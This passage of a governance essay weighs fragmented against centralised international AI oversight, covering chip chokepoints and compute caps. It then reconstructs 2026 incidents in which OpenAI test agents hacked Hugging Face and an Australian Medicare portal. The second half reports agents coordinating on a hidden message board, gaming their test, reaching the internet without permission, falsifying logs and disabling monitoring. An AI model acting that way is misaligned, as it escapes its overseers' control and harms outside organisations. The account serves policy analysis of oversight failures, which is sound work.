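Forum shopping and coordination could each count for or against a single international body. Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the desired answer. Rich countries moved the rules on patents and copyright from one UN body to another and then into the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums after talks stalled, and got a treaty banning the weapons. Coordination can come from a central body or develop among separate ones. Trade agreements merged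 into the WTO, although this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues took no position on whether to create a central body. They warned that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and recommended monitoring whether existing institutions conflict, coordinate and fill gaps on their own.

### What has happened since 2020

Fragmentation has done better on those three tests than a sceptic might have expected, but it has left the most dangerous gaps open. The institutes have begun to coordinate their testing, and three American states have nearly matching laws. But conflict has grown between the US federal government and both the states and the EU. Research exemptions remain unresolved, and there is still no common limit on what companies may build.

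Events have supported the warning about speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through. The Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after its proposal. The EU already had a parliament, a court and a civil service, while a new world body would start with none of these. California signed its law in September 2025 and brought it into force three months later, though the law required much less of companies.

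Forum shopping has been less of a problem inside the EU than between countries, because a company gains little from leaving a voluntary scheme if a compulsory one still applies to it. Companies can show compliance with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares. The law still binds both companies, and Christoph writes that companies outside the code can expect more demands for information.

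No equivalent exists between states. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

### Four calls for cooperation

Several competing proposals for AI governance appeared within three months of 2026. In September, more than 30 countries, mostly European, signed a call led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. They wanted compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reports, and proposed exploring a new international institution (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*).

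| Proposal | Who supports it | What it would do | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland–Norway call, September | More than 30 countries | Require testing; explore a body to set standards, help verify them and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds | National laws first; the new body's powers are undecided |
| Komaitis's network, October | A policy analyst | Connect national and regional institutes through shared methods, accreditation and exchanged evidence | Whatever each government's own law provides |
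| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Test models externally "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | None |
| UN Secretary-General's request, November | António Guterres | Agree on a global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Undecided |

France and Canada signed the Paris Call, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It trades depth for breadth, but still lacks the most important signatories.

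Guterres's one-year timetable looks unrealistic for a binding treaty, given how long smaller tasks have taken. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) leaves the content of the framework open, so a year might be enough if countries only have to agree on definitions and a way of reporting incidents.

Konstantinos Komaitis supports the testing that the Finnish and Norwegian leaders want, but doubts that a new global institution is the way to get it. He points out that nobody runs the internet. One organisation develops technical standards, regional registries hand out numerical addresses, and another body coordinates names. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, governments, companies and universities set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 they created a forum where the teams could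 warn one another.

He wants something similar for AI. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language that a laboratory in California would miss, and an evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi. Governments would then depend less on companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. The plan is persuasive as a way to find problems, and it would supply the independent reviewers who make a system with many centres safer than a system with one.

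Internet governance is less persuasive as a model for stopping anyone. Networks follow internet standards because they cannot connect to the others without them, so nobody has to enforce most of the rules. An AI model works just as well without a safety test, and it may reach customers sooner. The internet's emergency teams also formed after an attack that the internet survived. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. He treats this as a reason to spread expertise more widely, but concentration also makes a limit easier to enforce, because there are fewer places to inspect.

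### A body that could inspect data centres

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a much stronger plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would monitor training above 10²². OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the cap.

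Inspectors would enforce this mainly by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site that inspectors could monitor. Members could ask for inspections of places they suspected of hiding undeclared chips.

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a format that developers commonly use for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would need to run continuously for about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone cheating would therefore have to combine many hidden clusters or build a large one, which would use enough electricity for others to notice.

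Scher and colleagues' plan goes beyond inspection and would also ban research that makes dangerous training more efficient, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that such improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what had previously required 8 × 10²⁴. But checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, and a research ban would give governments a reason to watch scientists closely.

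This body would have central authority over a single dangerous activity, which is as much as Bostrom's argument supports. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Models that nobody can recall

Any limit that covers only some developers risks leakage, where the restricted activity shifts to developers outside the limit. Regional climate policies had the same problem. With AI, leakage can happen without a factory moving, because some companies let anyone download their finished models.

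The best downloadable model in early December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures suggest how long a government can keep a capability off the market by blocking the company that has it first. The June order against Anthropic lasted 19 days, much shorter than either gap. If a government blocked a closed model for a year, people could probably download something similar for at least the last five months.

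That estimate assumes the followers would keep up their pace. They might slow down if the leaders stopped publishing and releasing models that others can learn from, so a halt among the leaders could delay everyone somewhat. It could also give the followers a chance to take the lead.

The EU's power to recall a model has little effect once thousands of people have copies. The Commission can order a company to remove a file from its website and fine the company if it refuses, but the Commission cannot make every user delete the file. Inspecting a downloadable model is therefore most useful before release.

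China's government could control AI technology at its source. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft exempts technology already released as open source and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports (AsiaOne, October 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). China and the United States now both treat some AI models as goods whose export they may restrict, but they have not agreed on what to restrict.

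### Chips as a chokepoint

The best chips for training AI models depend on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the equipment for printing the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all the specialised memory the chips use.

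A chip needs parts or machines from several countries, so a single government can stop its production. This is the opposite of Hirshleifer's island, where one careless owner could flood everyone. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips there since 2022.

Smugglers also get chips past the chokepoint. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s working together, they would reach Scher's cap in about five hours. But they would need as much electricity as a small city, so inspectors would be more likely to find them than to find 16 chips in a basement.

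Restrictions also give the excluded country a reason to make its own chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, although it had not yet produced working chips. If China builds a complete supply chain, the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean governments will no longer be able to restrict its access to chips. Governments can also relax the restrictions sooner as part of a political bargain. That month, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

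### Could a handful of states enforce a limit?

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would certify a country if its government enforced common safety standards on the AI developers in its territory. Certified countries would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified ones, or to buy products that depend on AI from them. These restrictions are meant to let a few countries draw in the rest. As with the Montreal Protocol, a country would want to join once enough of its trading partners had.

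An international body could set standards and check national regulators without becoming a world government, while states kept the power to inspect and punish companies. Trade restrictions might sway most governments, but they only work on countries that need the trade. The United States and China are large enough to resist them, and each can build the AI systems in question, so both would have to accept limits on themselves.

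Such an arrangement would still be polycentric if several states made decisions independently, could check one another and followed common rules. The Commerce Department's action in June does not qualify, because one government acted alone under unpublished criteria. A coalition of chip-producing states that restricted others but not its own companies would not qualify either. To countries outside it, the coalition would look more like a small group of rulers, and they would have little say over a risk they share.

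Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but nine have them today. A treaty, international inspectors, and a group of supplier countries that restrict sensitive exports helped. Alliances also helped by making some governments feel safe without a bomb. None of this required a world state, although the treaty allowed five countries to keep weapons that it denied to everyone else.

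The inspectors could not force a government to stay in the treaty. North Korea expelled them in 2002, announced its withdrawal the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has so far survived North Korea having nuclear weapons, but one such departure from a limit on AI that has to hold everywhere could be enough to cause disaster.

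## How companies and governments responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. They finished within three days. By comparison, nearly four years passed between North Korea's expulsion of the nuclear inspectors and its first bomb test. The break-ins that summer did limited damage, but they are the best test so far of whether many overlapping authorities can notice a fast failure, stop it and learn from it.

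### The warnings before the July break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but the agents set up a shared message board and looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

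OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, according to its 26 August technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the hacking test. They advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

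OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how much the agents were communicating. A warning also failed to reach the people who needed it after the Davis-Besse incident of 1977, but OpenAI's warning only had to be passed on within one company.

The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and by 13 July they had copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff compared stolen login details with Hugging Face and realised on 20 July that their own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and stopped all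 use and training of the main model on 25 July.

Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing who was attacking. It first tried Anthropic's models, but their safety rules blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) reported. Having more than one supplier helped Hugging Face, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, but an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

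### Three months before Australia's leaders knew

Another break-in, on 19 June, took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent with the harmless task of researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It obtained both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

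Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. It did not email Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, until 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for the public to report security flaws. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened.

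Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might be affected.

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. The other nine still matter, because a safety institute cannot help in a fast-moving emergency if it hears about it more than a week after another part of its government does. Australia has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and planned an AI safety law for 2027.

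### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on 29 July, and published their report on 26 August.

They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers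 could use. Rules that apply only to released products would therefore not have covered most of the activity.

OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigation covered. Almost all the records the researchers read came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May and attacked OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded the questions an accident investigator would probably start with: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got, and how good OpenAI's investigation and remedies were.

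OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues said they had noted every important removal. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

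The three researchers also had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the researchers had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents had also tried to falsify their own records, and succeeded in about 7 per cent of those the researchers examined, although only in small, obvious trials. More capable agents might have left investigators with a false account.

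Another commenter wanted the law to require investigations like those the US National Transportation Safety Board conducts after plane crashes. In July METR had already urged all AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

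### OpenAI's two pauses

In August OpenAI slowed its model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many tasks involving Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

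OpenAI paused while Anthropic, a close rival, carried on, saying it did not need to slow down. Anthropic had said in February that it could no longer promise to pause if a close rival did not.

OpenAI's most useful change may be that staff called to a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, they had instead let the test continue. OpenAI is also expanding its use of software that reads agents' written reasoning, and wants it to notify staff of any worrying activity within 30 minutes. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had already received two alerts that summer without permanently ending the tests.

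OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping all training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the episode in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026). The August safeguards had evidently not kept every model contained, but the company's response was much firmer than in June. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though the main delay in June and July was in deciding to stop.

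The new safeguards also depend on monitoring that agents may be able to evade. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### A subpoena and a request from Brussels

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence on the 30th, and sued the company on 16 November.

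His complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but told the public about only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the incidents it allegedly left out may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. According to CPO Magazine, other developers disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did. Those disclosures suggest the problem is more widespread, but they do not explain why OpenAI let its tests continue after the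 June alert.

California is suing OpenAI's foundation and its company under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances that long predate frontier AI. It wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting each of the 700 attacking agents instead would raise the total to $3.5 million, which is still very little for OpenAI. A court order to change its practices or give up profits could matter much more, but no court has ruled yet.

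The European Commission gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's public admission. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office had requested information about security, monitoring and external evaluation. The office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not opened a formal case, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

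### How long each step took

The table counts days from the start of each break-in.

| Break-in | Date | What happened | Days | Who was told | Who could compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI found the breach in its records | 54 | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI |
| Medicare | 10 September | OpenAI sent an email | 83 | Services Australia | OpenAI; the agency controlled only its own portal |
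| Medicare | 19 September | Services Australia's finding reached national leaders | 92 | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute | Australia had no dedicated AI safety law |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion | 5 | The public | Hugging Face, over its own systems only |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | 9 | Hugging Face, then the public | OpenAI |
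| Hugging Face | 25 July | OpenAI stopped the main model | 14 | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 18 August | OpenAI announced a wider pause | 38 | The public | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 26 August | METR and Redwood published their findings | 46 | The public | Neither of them |
| Hugging Face | 30 September | California served a subpoena | 81 | OpenAI | California, over evidence |
| Hugging Face | 14 October | The Commission confirmed its requests | 95 | The public | The Commission, if the AI Act covers the tests |
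| Hugging Face | 16 November | California sued | 128 | A court and the public | The court, if California wins |

Governments lacked information as well as legal power. The US government showed with its June order against Anthropic that it could act quickly, but a government has to know about a failure before it can halt it.

### Did the overlapping bodies do their job?

Supporters of polycentric governance can point out that each body found something the others had missed. Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI, yet it detected the attack first and kept evidence that helped OpenAI identify its own agents. METR and Redwood revealed how many agents had taken part, and Transluce discovered the break-ins at two American government agencies. California obtained a count of incidents about three times as high as the public one. A single regulator might have accepted OpenAI's judgement in June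 that the test could continue, and nobody else could have corrected it.

The incidents also changed behaviour quickly. Within five months, OpenAI had adopted new rules for halting tests and had outside evaluators on its premises, six companies had signed the White House accord, and the EU had made its first demands under the new powers. American nuclear companies took about nine months after Three Mile Island to found their inspectorate, but it could inspect all of them. By contrast, OpenAI wrote most of its new rules for itself, the White House accord is voluntary, and Australia has yet to pass its law.

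Sceptics have the stronger argument about speed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California's first legal demand for evidence came 81 days after it began. Throughout the attack, only OpenAI could have shut the agents down, and it did not know what they were doing. Agents trying to cause lasting harm could have finished before METR's researchers first arrived, 18 days after the break-in began.

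Outside detection was also unreliable, since Hugging Face noticed its intruders but nobody in Australia noticed the ones there. After the break-ins, investigators depended largely on OpenAI's records and, in METR's case, on the dates OpenAI chose. Because they shared this evidence, they could all have missed whatever the records left out.

None of the incidents ended in catastrophe, but that is only mildly reassuring. If each of 80 incidents had carried an independent 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 9 per cent chance of avoiding one altogether. Future agents will also be more capable, so future incidents may be more dangerous.

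### What would settle the argument

To show that the system is learning, its supporters need evidence that break-ins are becoming rarer or less serious for a given amount of agent activity. Someone other than the developers would have to count them, because a fall in reported cases could just mean that companies are finding or disclosing fewer. Supporters also need to show that an outsider could raise the alarm within hours. Evaluators could help test this with an unannounced drill, in which they stage a harmless escape and time how long the company takes to stop it and how long regulators take to hear about it.

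Sceptics of polycentric governance need to show that a disastrous failure could come without smaller ones first. The events of 2026 are poor evidence for this, since OpenAI had warnings from May onwards and failed to act on them in time. Sceptics could better argue that warnings give no protection if they are ignored, but they would then have to explain why a stronger central authority would have heeded them. On 27 June the OpenAI staff closest to the evidence investigated the alert and let the test continue. An inspector with nothing to gain from finishing the test might have stopped it, but only with access to OpenAI's monitoring that day and the power to overrule its staff.
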